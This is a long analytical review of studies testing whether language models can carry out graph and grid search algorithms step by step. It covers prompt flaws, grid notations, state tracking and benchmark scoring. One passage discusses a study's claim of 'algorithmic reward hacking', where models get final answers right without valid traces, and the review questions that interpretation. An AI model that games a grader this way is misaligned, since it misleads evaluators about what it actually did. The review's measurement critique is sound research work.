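GridRoute's own worked example of Dijkstra's algorithm doesn't follow the algorithm, which processes frontier cells in order of distance from the start. The example begins at (3,7) and correctly gives three neighbours a distance of 1. It processes one of them, (3,8), and then moves on to (3,9) at distance 2 while (4,7) and (2,7) are still unprocessed at distance 1. It continues to (4,9) at distance 3 and (5,9) at distance 4, much as depth-first search would. As a result, it first gives (5,8) a distance of 5 and later has to correct it to 3, which can't happen with Dijkstra's algorithm on a grid where every move has the same weight. Soon after that, the example replaces the rest of the search with an instruction to traverse all points in the map, and gives the answer.

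The prompt states one algorithm, demonstrates another, and tells the model not to write any steps. Qwen 7B produced no compliant routes with it. Qwen 32B's share of feasible routes fell from 64%, 51% and 59% with the Dijkstra rules alone to 39%, 49% and 39%. GPT-4 Turbo's share improved overall, from 78%, 66% and 50% to 74%, 74% and 67%, mostly because it returned a compliant route in nearly every case. If GPT-4 Turbo had been following the demonstrated steps closely, a faulty demonstration should have made its results worse. More likely, it copied the answer format from the example and found the route by some other method.

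### Reasoning models

No published study appears to have run GridRoute's prompts on reasoning models. The nearest results are for related tasks. Xu and colleagues tested twelve models, including o4-mini, on breadth-first order in graphs of three sizes. Averaged across all their prompts, o4-mini scored 95% on the smallest graphs, 79% on the medium ones and 32% on the largest, which had 20 to 30 nodes. It scored highest of the twelve models at every size.

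Newer models do far better on mazes, even without being given an algorithm. Rodríguez Salgado gave models pictures of mazes and required an exact shortest path. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 15 of 100 mazes with reasoning switched off, 92 with low reasoning and 96 with medium. In their written reasoning, the models typically turned the picture into a text grid and then explored it cell by cell, which Rodríguez Salgado describes as breadth-first search in prose. That description is based on reading sample traces, and nobody checked whether breadth-first search permits each step.

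When the prompt explicitly told models not to build a grid or search it, they went back to the same method. If GridRoute were rerun, a current reasoning model would probably find a feasible route on nearly all of its maps, whichever algorithm the prompt named. But a model with such a strong habit of searching outwards from the start might well do so even when told to go depth-first. It could then return a 9-move path where depth-first search requires 181 moves, and still get a perfect score on GridRoute's metrics.

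## Reading walls and neighbours from a written grid

Every expansion in depth-first search or A* needs a correct list of the free cells next to the current one. A program reads this list from an array, but a language model has to work it out from the prompt, and one mistake can ruin an otherwise correct search. Suppose a model overlooks the wall at (1,2) on the 4×4 grid and then runs A* correctly. It removes (1,0), (1,1), (1,2) and (1,3) from the open list in turn, all with f = 3, and returns a 3-move path through the wall. A grader who sees only the path can't tell this model from one that never tried to run A*.

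In several recent studies relevant to this step, models have to give a path or the next move but can use any method. These studies can locate a failing component, but they do not measure whether a model can follow a procedure, because none of them prescribes a search algorithm.

### One cell in four notations

In an example grid, the cell (1,1) has a wall to its right and free cells above, below and to its left. How hard this is to work out depends on how the grid is presented to the model.

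| Notation | What the prompt contains | What the lookup for (1,1) requires |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle coordinates | (1,2) and (2,2), or a rectangle with these corners | Work out the four adjacent coordinates, drop any that are off the grid, and compare the rest with every obstacle |
| List of connections | 17 pairs of linked cells, such as (1,1)–(0,1) | Find the three pairs that contain (1,1) |
| Character drawing | Four lines of four characters | Find the second character of the second line, then the characters beside, above and below it |
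| Image | Pixels | Make out the rows and columns, count to the cell, and recognise what surrounds it |

The list of connections needs no arithmetic, because whoever wrote the prompt has already looked up each cell's neighbours. In a drawing, a cell's left and right neighbours are next to it in the text, but the neighbours above and below are a full line away. If the drawing has no spaces and a line break counts as one character, that distance is 5 characters on this grid and 31 on a grid 30 cells wide. Models also read text as tokens, which can merge several characters, and this makes it harder to count along a line.

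Some prompts give coordinates with the column first. A model that reads them as row first would misplace the wall at (1,2), putting it in the free cell (2,1).

In the example grid, a wall fills a whole cell, but many maze generators put thin walls between two open cells. A list of connections can represent both kinds. Van Noesel (2026) points out in *Navigating Mazes with Large Language Models*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, that a drawing has to give thin walls their own cells, which turns an n×n maze into a (2n+1)×(2n+1) grid.

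### Lists against drawings

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, tested four models on mazes written both as lists of connections and as character drawings. They used 50 mazes of each size from 5×5 to 9×9, with the start and goal in opposite corners. The prompts asked for the path alone, step-by-step reasoning followed by the path, or the path followed by an explanation. The table gives percentage accuracy on 5×5, 7×7 and 9×9 mazes when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning first and included no solved examples.

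| Model | List of connections | Drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86, 80, 42 | 34, 16, 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78, 60, 24 | 26, 8, 14 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74, 40, 24 | 30, 14, 10 |
| GPT-5 mini | 30, 24, 8 | 32, 16, 12 |

On the smallest mazes, Gemini solved 43 of 50 from the list and 17 of 50 from the drawing. The gap is too large to be due to chance, and adding three or five solved examples to the prompt did not close it. Li, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models use heuristics tied to one notation and have no robust model of the space.

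The list also helped Gemini when it gave the path first and explained it afterwards. It scored 78% on 5×5 mazes with the list and 30% with the drawing. When prompted for the path alone, Gemini did better with the drawing, scoring 34% compared with 8% with the list. In that condition, it most often failed by heading towards the goal and ignoring the walls.

The comparison itself is also flawed, because an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched one reference path, although the mazes contain loops and often have several routes. In a separate task, GPT-5 mini correctly answered all 200 true-or-false questions about which of two cells was closer along the corridors of 5×5 mazes given as lists. It can therefore read the lists, so its 30% on paths probably has another cause, such as good paths that differed from the reference.

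The drawings may have been faulty too. In the paper's printed list for a 5×5 maze, (0,3) and (0,4) are adjacent open cells with no link between them, and a drawing with one character per cell can't show a wall between two open cells. The paper doesn't describe how the lists were converted into drawings. If the conversion added cells for the walls, a 5×5 maze became an 11×11 drawing with a path about twice as long, so the drawings differed from the lists in size and path length as well as notation. Neither of the printed examples can be solved. In the drawing, the end cell is in a corner, closed off by walls above and to the left. The list has two unconnected parts, with the start in one and the target in the other. These may only be mistakes in the examples, but all four models scored between 26% and 34% on the 5×5 drawings, which is what one would expect if many of the drawings had no correct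 answer.

Other experiments support the general direction of the result. *Lost in Aggregation* (Jiang, Luo and Meng, 2026) used mazes with exactly one route between any two cells, which removes the scoring problem. On mazes up to 7×7, DeepSeek-V3 found a legal route in 70% of cases from a list of open cells, 53% from a description in words, 30% from a drawing and 5% from an image. GPT-4o did about equally badly with the list (15%) and the drawing (14%).

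Van Noesel compared eleven maze notations on two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without it, using mazes of 3×3, 6×6 and 15×15 cells. The score was the share of the correct path that the model completed before its first mistake. Both models did best with a structured file that lists each cell's neighbours. This was also the longest notation, so prompt length was not the main obstacle. Both models did worst with drawings and images, and errors often occurred before any search could begin. On the two larger sizes, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the wrong starting cell in 55% of cases with drawings and 78% with images.

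In the thesis, Van Noesel also looked for signs of algorithms in Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning by searching for words such as "queue", "visited" and "parent". He left out the phrase "Breadth-First Search" because the model often mentioned that algorithm without using it. Scores were higher for notations that produced more of these words, and lower for those that produced more talk of rules of thumb, such as heading down and to the right.

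The correlation doesn't show that running an algorithm raises the score, because it compares averages for whole notations, and a list of neighbours makes a search easier both to write out and to get right. Algorithm words appeared in fewer than 20% of runs with drawings, images and two of the formats that describe a maze cell by cell, but scores were much higher with those two formats than with drawings and images. Van Noesel attributes the difference in scores to misread input.

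### Looking up one cell

A low score on whole mazes could come from bad lookups or bad planning, so Jiang and colleagues also asked models which directions were open from a single cell. With four options, guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B averaged between 32% and 56%, depending on maze size. But when asked to list the open cells in a given row of the same maze, they were right 92–100% of the time. They could find and copy the relevant text but often failed to combine it into a set of neighbours.

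The same models mostly made legal moves when they wrote out a path, but this requires finding only one free neighbour of each cell. Depth-first search and A* need all the free neighbours of each cell they expand, so a model can write long stretches of legal path and still be unable to list those neighbours at every step.

In *Lost in the Grid*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can find the right cells in a grid separately from whether they know the rules. They used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled board, and asked whether a single move would be a walk, a push, or a failure for one of three reasons. Given a text drawing of the board, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and InternVL3.5-8B were right 22–30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When the researchers replaced the board with a statement of what the next two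 cells in the direction of the move contained, accuracy rose to 98%, 96% and 89%, respectively. These models knew the rules but couldn't find the cells to apply them to. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a reasoning model, scored 81% from the drawing.

Another way to test the lookup is to correct it and see whether the plans improve. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners* (Kumar and Cohen, 2026) tried this with DeepSeek-V3 on an 8×8 grid divided into two rooms. With a plain prompt and a drawing of the grid, 16% of the model's plans contained no illegal move, and none reached the goal. A second prompt described a set of subroutines without giving their code, including one that returns the legal moves from a cell, and asked the model to write out the calls and results as if a program were running. The share of plans with no illegal move rose to 40%.

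Next, they gave the model training problems and used a simulator to find the first illegal move in each plan. They then added the correct result of the lookup at that cell to the prompt. The simulator could also correct the first legal move that led away from the shortest route. After 60 training problems, 89% of plans on new problems had no illegal move, and all of those reached the goal. The corrections took up about 2,000 characters. With 20,000 characters of complete solved routes instead, only 21% of plans had no illegal move.

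The size of this improvement suggests that misread neighbours caused most of the failures, but it doesn't mean that the model learned to read grids. Each correction lists the legal moves from one cell of one map, and the test problems used that same map with different starts and goals. Sixty problems can supply up to sixty such facts about a grid with 64 cells, so the corrections in effect gradually added a partial list of connections to the prompt. On a 10×10 maze, the model did no worse after the corrections when the drawing was left out, with 57% of plans containing no illegal move, compared with 40% when the drawing was included.

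Kumar and Cohen also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 supply the corrections by reading the drawing of the 10×10 maze, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the planner. With Sonnet's corrections, 35% of Haiku's plans had no illegal moves, compared with 57% with the simulator's corrections and 36% when half of the simulator's corrections were deliberately corrupted. Sonnet apparently misread the drawing often enough to lower the share of legal plans about as much as the corruption did.

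### Walls, jumps and loops

The main type of error depends on what the model has to write. When it plans a whole path from a map, the main problem is illegal steps. Kumar and Cohen found this on every type of problem they tried. In GridRoute, paths through obstacles also made up a growing share of failures among the larger models.

Jiang and colleagues classified the first error in 1,484 failed attempts, sometimes with more than one label. In 35% the path jumped to a cell that wasn't adjacent, and in 15% it went through a wall. Wall errors rose from 6% of first errors in 3×3 mazes to 37% in 30×30 mazes. Wrong turns at junctions were more common than either kind of error, but a wrong turn is a mistake only in a finished path, because depth-first search routinely enters wrong branches and backs out of them.

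Models fail differently when they don't have to find the walls themselves. In *MazeEval* (Einarsson, 2025), models moved through mazes one step at a time by calling a function. Before each move, the prompt gave the current position, the goal, the number of free cells in every direction, and a complete record of earlier positions and what was visible from them. Models rarely walked into walls, averaging 0.8 hits even in failed runs. Instead, every failure came from looping, with the model visiting the same cell ten times.

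The rules of the test partly explain that last result. A run could end only in success, at a tenth visit to some cell, or after 3n² moves in an n×n maze. Hitting walls could not end a run, however often it happened, but a model that steps back and forth between two cells reaches the tenth visit after about 20 moves, well before the limit of 75 on even the smallest maze. Still, the models revisited cells even though they could see their full history. Claude Opus 4 backtracked 6.8 times on average in 5×5 mazes and 68.6 times in 12×12 mazes.

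Size limits varied widely between models. With five mazes per size, the largest maze that Claude Sonnet 4 solved was 12×12, while Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 11×11 and GPT-4o reached 8×8. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved every maze up to 15×15 and a single 30×30 maze, but failed at 40×40. Sonnet 4's limit fell from 12×12 to 8×8 when the prompt was in Icelandic, although the mazes and distances were identical.

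Later work in which models move one step at a time has also found a gap between small models and reasoning models. In *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026), four inexpensive models chose each move from a history of their actions and the results, and none did better than a random walk on mazes of 5×4 cells or larger. *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* (Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte, 2026) tested nine models on drawings of 19×21 cells that started out mostly hidden. The reasoning models reliably reached the goal on all three layouts, though not by the shortest routes. Some models tended to choose up or right regardless of the map, which could trap them in loops. Showing the models five example moves, including one into a wall, reduced illegal moves, mainly for the reasoning models.

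### The newest models

More recent models have far less trouble with text grids. Rodríguez Salgado tested models on pictures of mazes and also gave some of them the correct grid as text. With the text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 80% of the mazes instead of 6%, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 90% instead of 31%. Most of their failures on pictures therefore came from misreading the picture. Sonnet 4.6's 80% is hard to reconcile with the poor corrections it gave Kumar and Cohen, but a model that writes out a long search may get several chances to check the same cell.

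Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the newest models in any of these studies, on 225 mazes as well as on Sokoban. The boards measured 6×6 to 10×10 including the outer wall, and the shortest paths had 2 to 17 moves. The table gives results in percent.

| Task | GPT-6.1, text | GPT-6.1, image | Gemini 3.8 Flash, text | Gemini 3.8 Flash, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a single move | 87.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
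| Whole maze in one answer | 82.2 | 89.3 | 98.7 | 97.8 |
| Maze solved up to three moves at a time | 96.4 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

In the scoring for whole mazes, a move into a wall left the player in place and the plan continued. Plans could use up to three times as many moves as the shortest path. A model could hit walls and still get credit, so these figures don't measure the share of paths with only legal moves.

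GPT-6.1 did worse with the character drawing than with the image, the reverse of the older models' results. But how well it read images depended heavily on how they were drawn. On maze boards with flat colours and no grid lines, it gave the correct coordinates of a marked cell only 43% of the time. Adding row and column numbers along the edges raised this to 89%.

If Gemini 3.8 Flash fails to carry out depth-first search on a text maze of this size, misread walls are unlikely to be the cause. GPT-6.1 got one in eight single moves wrong from text, so if it failed, a tester would still have to rule out misread walls.

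## Keeping track of the frontier and the visited cells

A model can read every wall correctly and still lose track of the search, because each round changes the lists of frontier and visited cells that the next round depends on. In each round of depth-first search, the model has to pop a cell from the stack, mark it as visited and push any unvisited neighbours. In A*, it also has to find the cell with the lowest score on the open list and re-rank any open neighbour that it has now reached by a shorter path.

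A program does all this by overwriting its memory, but a language model can only add text. When it removes a cell from the stack, the cell is still there in the earlier lines. The model can write out the whole stack again after every step, as the tables for the 4×4 grid do. The depth-first run there has 15 pushes, but its stack column contains 55 entries, so 40 of them are copies, and the model could get any of them wrong. Alternatively, the model can write only the changes. That is much shorter, but the model then has to work out the current stack from the history. At step 9 of that run, it would have to work out that the top cell is (3,2), which it pushed at step 6, because it has since removed the two cells it pushed on top of it.

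Several studies examine how models keep track of the frontier and the visited nodes in graphs given as edge lists, which list the links between nodes. The model still has to find a node's links in the list, but it doesn't have to count along rows or look for walls.

### What one missed update does

Take a graph with five nodes and six links, where the numbers are lengths:

```
A–B 4    A–C 1    B–C 2    B–D 1    C–D 5    D–E 3
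```

Depth-first search ignores the lengths. Starting from A and pushing neighbours in alphabetical order, it goes like this, with the top of the stack on the right:

| Step | Popped | Pushed | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, C | B C |
| 2 | C | B, D | B B D |
| 3 | D | B, E | B B B E |
| 4 | E | nothing | B B B |
| 5 | B | nothing | B B |

The search then discards the two remaining copies of B. It has visited the nodes in the order A, C, D, E, B.

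Failing to push a cell can be harmless or can make the answer wrong, depending on the cell. If the model fails to push B at step 3, two copies of B are still on the stack, so the order of visits doesn't change and the only difference is one fewer discard at the end. If it fails to push E at the same step, E is never visited, because D is its only neighbour, and the model wrongly reports that E can't be reached.

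Forgetting to mark a node as visited falls in between. If the model doesn't add C to the visited set at step 2, it pushes C again from D at step 3 and later expands it a second time. This gives the wrong order of visits (A, C, D, E, C, B), but the list of nodes reachable from A and the path to E are still right. A grader who checks only the list or the path will therefore miss the error.

Unlike depth-first search, Dijkstra's algorithm, which is A* with every estimate set to zero, has to lower the distance of a node on the frontier when it finds a shorter path to that node. The next table shows the correct run from A to E, and the same run if the model fails to lower B's distance from 4 to 3 while processing C.

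| Removed | Frontier, correct run | Frontier, one update missed |
|---|---|---|
| A | C 1, B 4 | C 1, B 4 |
| C | B 3, D 6 | B 4, D 6 |
| B | D 4 | D 5 |
| D | E 7 | E 8 |

The correct path is A, C, B, D, E, with length 7, but the faulty run returns A, B, D, E, with length 8. Every line after the mistake follows correctly from the one before, so a reader who starts checking at the third row will find nothing wrong. Even the order in which nodes leave the frontier is right. Neither A* run on the 4×4 grid required lowering a score, so a model could get that grid right without being able to lower one.

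### Early tests on GPT-4 and GPT-4o

Yang and Tomar (2023), in *On the Planning, Search, and Memorization Capabilities of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to run depth-first search, breadth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm on directed graphs with weighted links. The graphs ranged from 5 to 95 nodes in steps of 10, with 20 graphs of each size. The prompts named the algorithm without describing it, and an answer counted as accurate if it gave the path the algorithm would produce, whether or not that path was the shortest. Accuracy fell for all three algorithms as the graphs grew, and Yang and Tomar conclude that GPT-4 can do only simple graph search.

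The scoring rule is good because it doesn't penalize a model for following depth-first search to a long path. But the printed prompt conflicts with this rule: it tells GPT-4 to run depth-first search "to find the shortest path", and a model that prioritized finding the shortest path would lose marks.

In the printed five-node example, GPT-4 gives the same path, A to C to E, for all three algorithms. The links in its written steps form a tree, which has only one route between any two nodes, so any correct method must return this path on those links. For Dijkstra's algorithm, GPT-4 lists the distances and unvisited nodes as it goes, but for depth-first search it writes only the order of visits and the path, with no stack.

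Yang and Tomar also write that GPT-4 has limited ability to run algorithms like A*, but they didn't test A*. They infer this from a game of noughts and crosses in which GPT-4 lost track of the pieces on the board and misapplied a scoring rule it had written itself. Losing track of the board is relevant because A* requires keeping track of the frontier and the visited cells, but one game is weak evidence of how well GPT-4 would do that.

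*Are Large-Language Models Graph Algorithmic Reasoners?* (Taylor, Cuturrufo and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAGMA, a benchmark that scores the steps as well as the answer. It covers breadth-first search, depth-first search, Dijkstra's algorithm, Floyd–Warshall and Prim's algorithm. Floyd–Warshall finds the shortest distance between every pair of nodes, and Prim's algorithm finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the nodes. The graphs have between 5 and 15 nodes, or 20, or 50, and each possible link is present with probability one half.

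MAGMA presents each run as a conversation. The model gets the edge list and the correct results of all earlier steps, and has to give the result of the next step. Mistakes therefore can't carry over to later steps, and the score measures how well the model makes one update to a correct record. The model never has to write the algorithm's queue or stack in this record. For breadth-first search it lists the nodes known to be reachable, and for depth-first search it lists the connected components found so far.

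The table gives the percentage of intermediate steps that exactly matched the reference, on graphs of 5, 10 and 15 nodes. GPT-4o had no training on the task but could reason before answering. Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned the other model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, on about a thousand runs of each algorithm for most graph sizes.

| Algorithm | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on steps |
|---|---|---|
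| Breadth-first search | 12.5, 10.9, 8.9 | 93.3, 74.0, 38.6 |
| Depth-first search | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 74.0, 70.3, 77.2 |
| Dijkstra | 28.7, 9.7, 0.8 | 61.3, 42.2, 58.6 |
| Floyd–Warshall | 19.5, 0.6, 0.1 | 64.7, 52.8, 30.9 |
| Prim | 12.6, 1.5, 0.2 | 63.4, 48.1, 54.3 |

(The other three fine-tuned models score exactly zero on ten-node graphs for every algorithm, and far better on most neighbouring sizes, so those runs presumably failed for technical reasons.)

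GPT-4o's figures are suspiciously low. It was marked wrong on 99.5% of intermediate depth-first steps on five nodes, even though it was given the previous steps and the older GPT-4 had written out a breadth-first search in good order. The results for whole runs suggest another explanation. In the printed example, a depth-first run on four nodes has four steps. If runs always have as many steps as nodes, GPT-4o's scores of 0.5% on intermediate steps and 11.2% on all steps together imply that it got the last step right about 54% of the time.

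That is what one would expect if GPT-4o often solved the whole problem at once. The prompt asks for "all known connected components" and doesn't say how far the search has got. A model that answers with the finished component will be right only at the last step. Its other answers should be marked wrong because it hasn't followed the step-by-step procedure, but this is a different error from updating the record incorrectly.

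Formatting probably lowered GPT-4o's score as well. By the same calculation, it got only about 15% of last steps right on ten-node graphs. About 98% of random graphs of that size and density are connected, so listing every node should have been right far more often. An answer without the expected opening words counted as an error, and the printed depth-first prompt is the only one of the five that doesn't specify a format. The fine-tuned models learned the format and the meaning of a "step" from their training examples, so skill at the algorithm doesn't fully explain their lead over GPT-4o.

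Taylor and colleagues also assume that each run has only one correct sequence of steps. This is true only if the neighbour order is fixed, and the printed prompts don't fix it.

In a third version of Taylor and colleagues' training data, the prompts also contained the current queue or stack, the node just removed and its unvisited neighbours, so the model no longer had to keep track of them. Accuracy on intermediate steps fell. Taylor and colleagues attribute this to the models' sensitivity to extra information. Another possible explanation is that a model trained to predict the list of reachable nodes has little need for a queue.

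### Writing out the whole state

In *GraphStateEval*, Kapoor, Kumar and colleagues set a much harder task. At every iteration of the loop, the model has to write the algorithm's complete memory: the queue, stack or priority queue, the visited set, and the neighbour lists. Nobody corrects it along the way, so each step builds on whatever the model wrote before. A program produces the reference trace, so new problems take no effort to generate, and fixed tie-breaking rules ensure that each problem has exactly one trace.

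They tested only Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model with downloadable weights, on breadth-first search, depth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm. One prompt described the algorithm in ordinary language and another gave its source code. Neither included solved examples. The graphs had 3 to 12 nodes and came in five shapes, including paths, sparse random graphs, dense random graphs and complete graphs, where every node is linked to every other. They used two scores. Step-exact match compares the written memory with the reference at each step, while final-answer correctness measures only whether the result is right.

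The accuracy of Gemma's traces depended heavily on the shape of the graph. On paths, the traces were nearly perfect at every size. On sparse random graphs, they got substantially worse beyond about 6 nodes. On dense random graphs and complete graphs, they often stayed accurate up to about 10 nodes, even though these graphs have many more links.

Kapoor and colleagues attribute this to shallower traversals. In a complete graph, breadth-first search discovers every node in its first expansion. After that it finds nothing new, and the queue just gets shorter:

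```
complete graph, 6 nodes:   1 2 3 4 5  →  2 3 4 5  →  3 4 5  →  4 5  →  5
path, 6 nodes:             1  →  2  →  3  →  4  →  5
```

In a sparse random graph, the search discovers new nodes throughout the run. Some expansions add two nodes, some add none, and the queue mixes nodes from different parents. To write the next line, the model has to look up the neighbors of the node at the front of the queue, check each against the visited set, and add the new ones behind those already in the queue.

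This suggests that a model may get the good results by continuing a pattern, without running the search. On the complete graph, it can copy the previous line and drop the first entry. On the path, it only has to write the next number. Copying the pattern stops working on sparse random graphs, where Gemma began to fail at 6 nodes. Output length doesn't explain the failures, because the neighbour lists are longest in the complete graph.

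The explanation fits Dijkstra's algorithm fairly well too, though a late shortcut can still force it to lower a distance. It doesn't fit depth-first search. In a complete graph, depth-first search moves from each node to an unvisited one until it has used them all, so the traversal is as deep as it can possibly be. With the stack described earlier, a ten-node complete graph takes 45 pushes, and the stack grows to 37 entries. If the program instead runs Tarjan's "quick search", which marks nodes as they go onto the stack, there are only 9 pushes and the traversal is shallow. (On a complete graph both versions visit the nodes in the same order, so the answer wouldn't reveal the difference.)

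All the results come from one random seed, and Kapoor and colleagues describe them as exploratory. The thresholds of 6 and 10 nodes are rough figures for one small model, and a second seed might change them.

The other main finding is that final answers were right more often than traces, for all three algorithms. Kapoor and colleagues call this "algorithmic reward hacking", a term borrowed from cases in which a model exploits the way it is scored, but the gap alone doesn't show that kind of exploitation. On the five-node graph above, a model that forgets to mark C writes a wrong trace and can still reach the right path to E by following its own faulty steps. Forgetting to mark a node with many links is especially unlikely to change the answer, because the search usually finds that node again from another one. We should therefore expect some gap from any model that makes mistakes, even one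 that takes its answer from its trace. Some of the gap may also come from models that find the answer separately from the trace.

Either way, a grader who looked only at the answers would have greatly overestimated how well Gemma runs these algorithms.

### Leaving the record to a program

If keeping track of the search state is the problem, having a program do it should help. Podstawski (2026), in *Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models*, tried this with two very small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, on graphs of 20 to 30 nodes. At each step, the model receives the graph and the current state of the algorithm as text and replies with the next action on one line. A program carries out the action and writes the new state, so the model never has to copy a stack or remember what it visited.

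Without further training, neither model completed a single run correctly in 1,800 attempts across six algorithms and 150 test graphs. Asking for a short rationale before each action also produced no correct runs in 1,800 attempts. Podstawski then fine-tuned a separate version of each model for every algorithm, using 900 other graphs. The table shows how often, in percent, the fine-tuned models chose the right action from a correct state and how often they got the right final result when left to run from start to finish.

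| Algorithm | Llama, single step | Llama, whole run | Qwen, single step | Qwen, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9 | 97.3 | 97.0 | 95.3 |
| Depth-first search | 99.8 | 96.0 | 97.0 | 94.0 |
| Dijkstra | 83.5 | 13.3 | 86.7 | 17.3 |

The model does much worse on Dijkstra's algorithm than on breadth-first or depth-first search even at a single step, so the gap isn't only due to small errors adding up over a run. The Dijkstra runs are also no longer than the others, at about 25 steps each. The gap comes from what the program leaves for the model to do. In breadth-first and depth-first search, the program takes the next node off the queue or stack, and the model only has to say which neighbours to add. In Dijkstra's algorithm, the model has to pick the node with the lowest distance and work out all the changed distances. A* requires both of these tasks and also adds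 an estimate to every score.

Arbitrary tie-breaking can't explain the low figures for whole runs, because the experiment scored each run on the full set of shortest distances, which is the same whichever node goes first in a tie. The experiment doesn't show whether choosing the node or updating the distances caused more errors, because each action combines both.

The models' scores of 94–96% on depth-first search might be for a different algorithm. The action consists of the "newly discovered neighbours", which suggests that the program marks nodes when it pushes them onto the stack. If so, the models learned Tarjan's "quick search" instead.

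### Breadth-first search over very long lists

Despite these results, the strongest language models can handle a graph with thousands of links. In GraphWalks, a benchmark that OpenAI introduced in 2025 with its GPT-4.1 models, a directed graph fills the model's context, the stretch of text that it can take in at once. Each node's name is a long hexadecimal code that gives no hint of the node's place in the graph. The prompt gives a random starting node, and the model must list either the nodes that a breadth-first search reaches at a certain depth or the starting node's parents, meaning the nodes that link to it.

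The answer is a set of nodes, and the score is F1, which combines two proportions. Precision P is the share of the returned nodes that are correct, and recall R is the share of the correct nodes that the model returned:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If 20 nodes are correct and the model returns 18 of them along with 2 wrong ones, then precision, recall and F1 are all 90%. A benchmark result is an average over many problems, so 90% could mean that nearly every answer has a few errors, or that nine answers in ten are perfect and the rest contain no correct nodes.

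A system card is the report that a developer publishes alongside a new model. In its card of June 2026 for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic gives these F1 scores, for subsets of problems labelled by context length in tokens:

| Task | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search, 256,000 tokens | 91.1 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 73.7 |
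| Breadth-first search, 1 million tokens | 79.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 45.4 |
| Parents, 256,000 tokens | 99.96 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 90.1 |
| Parents, 1 million tokens | 97.5 | 95.5 | 83.3 | 58.5 |

Finding a node's parents takes a single lookup, with no frontier or visited set to track, so it serves as a control for breadth-first search. At 256,000 tokens, Mythos 5 almost never gets the lookup wrong. In each of four trials it missed one node in one problem, and in the fifth it missed none. It scores 91.1 on breadth-first search, and most of the loss probably comes from carrying the search through several layers rather than from finding links in the text. At a million tokens, GPT-5.5 scores only 58.5 on the control, so many of its errors at that length come from the lookup itself.

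The comparison between companies is less reliable. GPT-5.5's scores come from OpenAI, while Anthropic changed both the scoring and the prompt for its own models. It gives an empty answer full marks when the correct answer contains no nodes. Its prompt asks for nodes at exactly the given depth, whereas the original could also mean all nodes up to that depth. A model that read the original that way would also return the earlier layers and lose precision.

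Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 lists only one long-context test, ProgramBench, in which the model rebuilds a piece of software from its compiled form and documentation. The September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also lists ProgramBench as its only long-context test, and Anthropic praises it there for tasks that resemble practical use. Neither card adds a GraphWalks score to the series.

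Even a very high score would be weak evidence of which procedure a model followed. GraphWalks checks only which nodes are returned, not their order, so a model doesn't need a queue. It can collect each layer as an unordered set or find the distances by some other method. It can also score well without properly tracking visited nodes. Suppose 20 nodes lie at the requested depth, and the model never checks whether it has seen a node before. If some edges lead back to three nodes from earlier layers, it returns 23 nodes, including all 20 correct ones. Precision is 87%, recall is 100%, and F1 is 93%, which is higher than Mythos 5's average.

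## Knowing an algorithm and carrying it out

A model can explain that depth-first search pops the most recently pushed cell first, and may still lose track of its stack when it runs the search. It can also write a couple of dozen lines of code that find the 9-move path on the 4×4 grid when a computer runs them. Running the search in text is a different task, because the model itself has to produce all twelve pops in the right order.

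The explanation of an algorithm and the program that implements it are the same length for a 4×4 grid as for a 30×30 one, but the run is longer on the larger grid. A model can therefore reliably explain the algorithm and write the program but fail to carry it out. People argued publicly about this difference in 2025, mostly over a puzzle that involves no search.

### The Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

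Most positions in the Tower of Hanoi allow three legal moves, but only one belongs to the shortest solution, and a simple rule finds it. On odd-numbered moves, the smallest disk goes to the next peg, always in the same direction round the three. On even-numbered moves, the solver makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The solver never has to store an alternative or back out of a dead end. The puzzle therefore tests whether a model can keep applying a known procedure to a changing position, and neither failure nor success is evidence of how well the model can search or maintain a frontier.

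*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on this puzzle and three others, usually with 25 responses for each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, and any legal solution counted, even if it was longer than necessary. Accuracy collapsed as the puzzles grew. The paper presents these results in charts. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, read them as showing Claude below 80% with seven disks and almost never right with eight (*A knockout blow for LLMs*, Communications of the ACM).

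The researchers then added pseudocode for the standard recursive solution to the prompt. To move n disks, the algorithm moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. Accuracy collapsed at roughly the same number of disks as without the pseudocode. The blogger Goedecke reads the chart as showing that some model managed one more disk.

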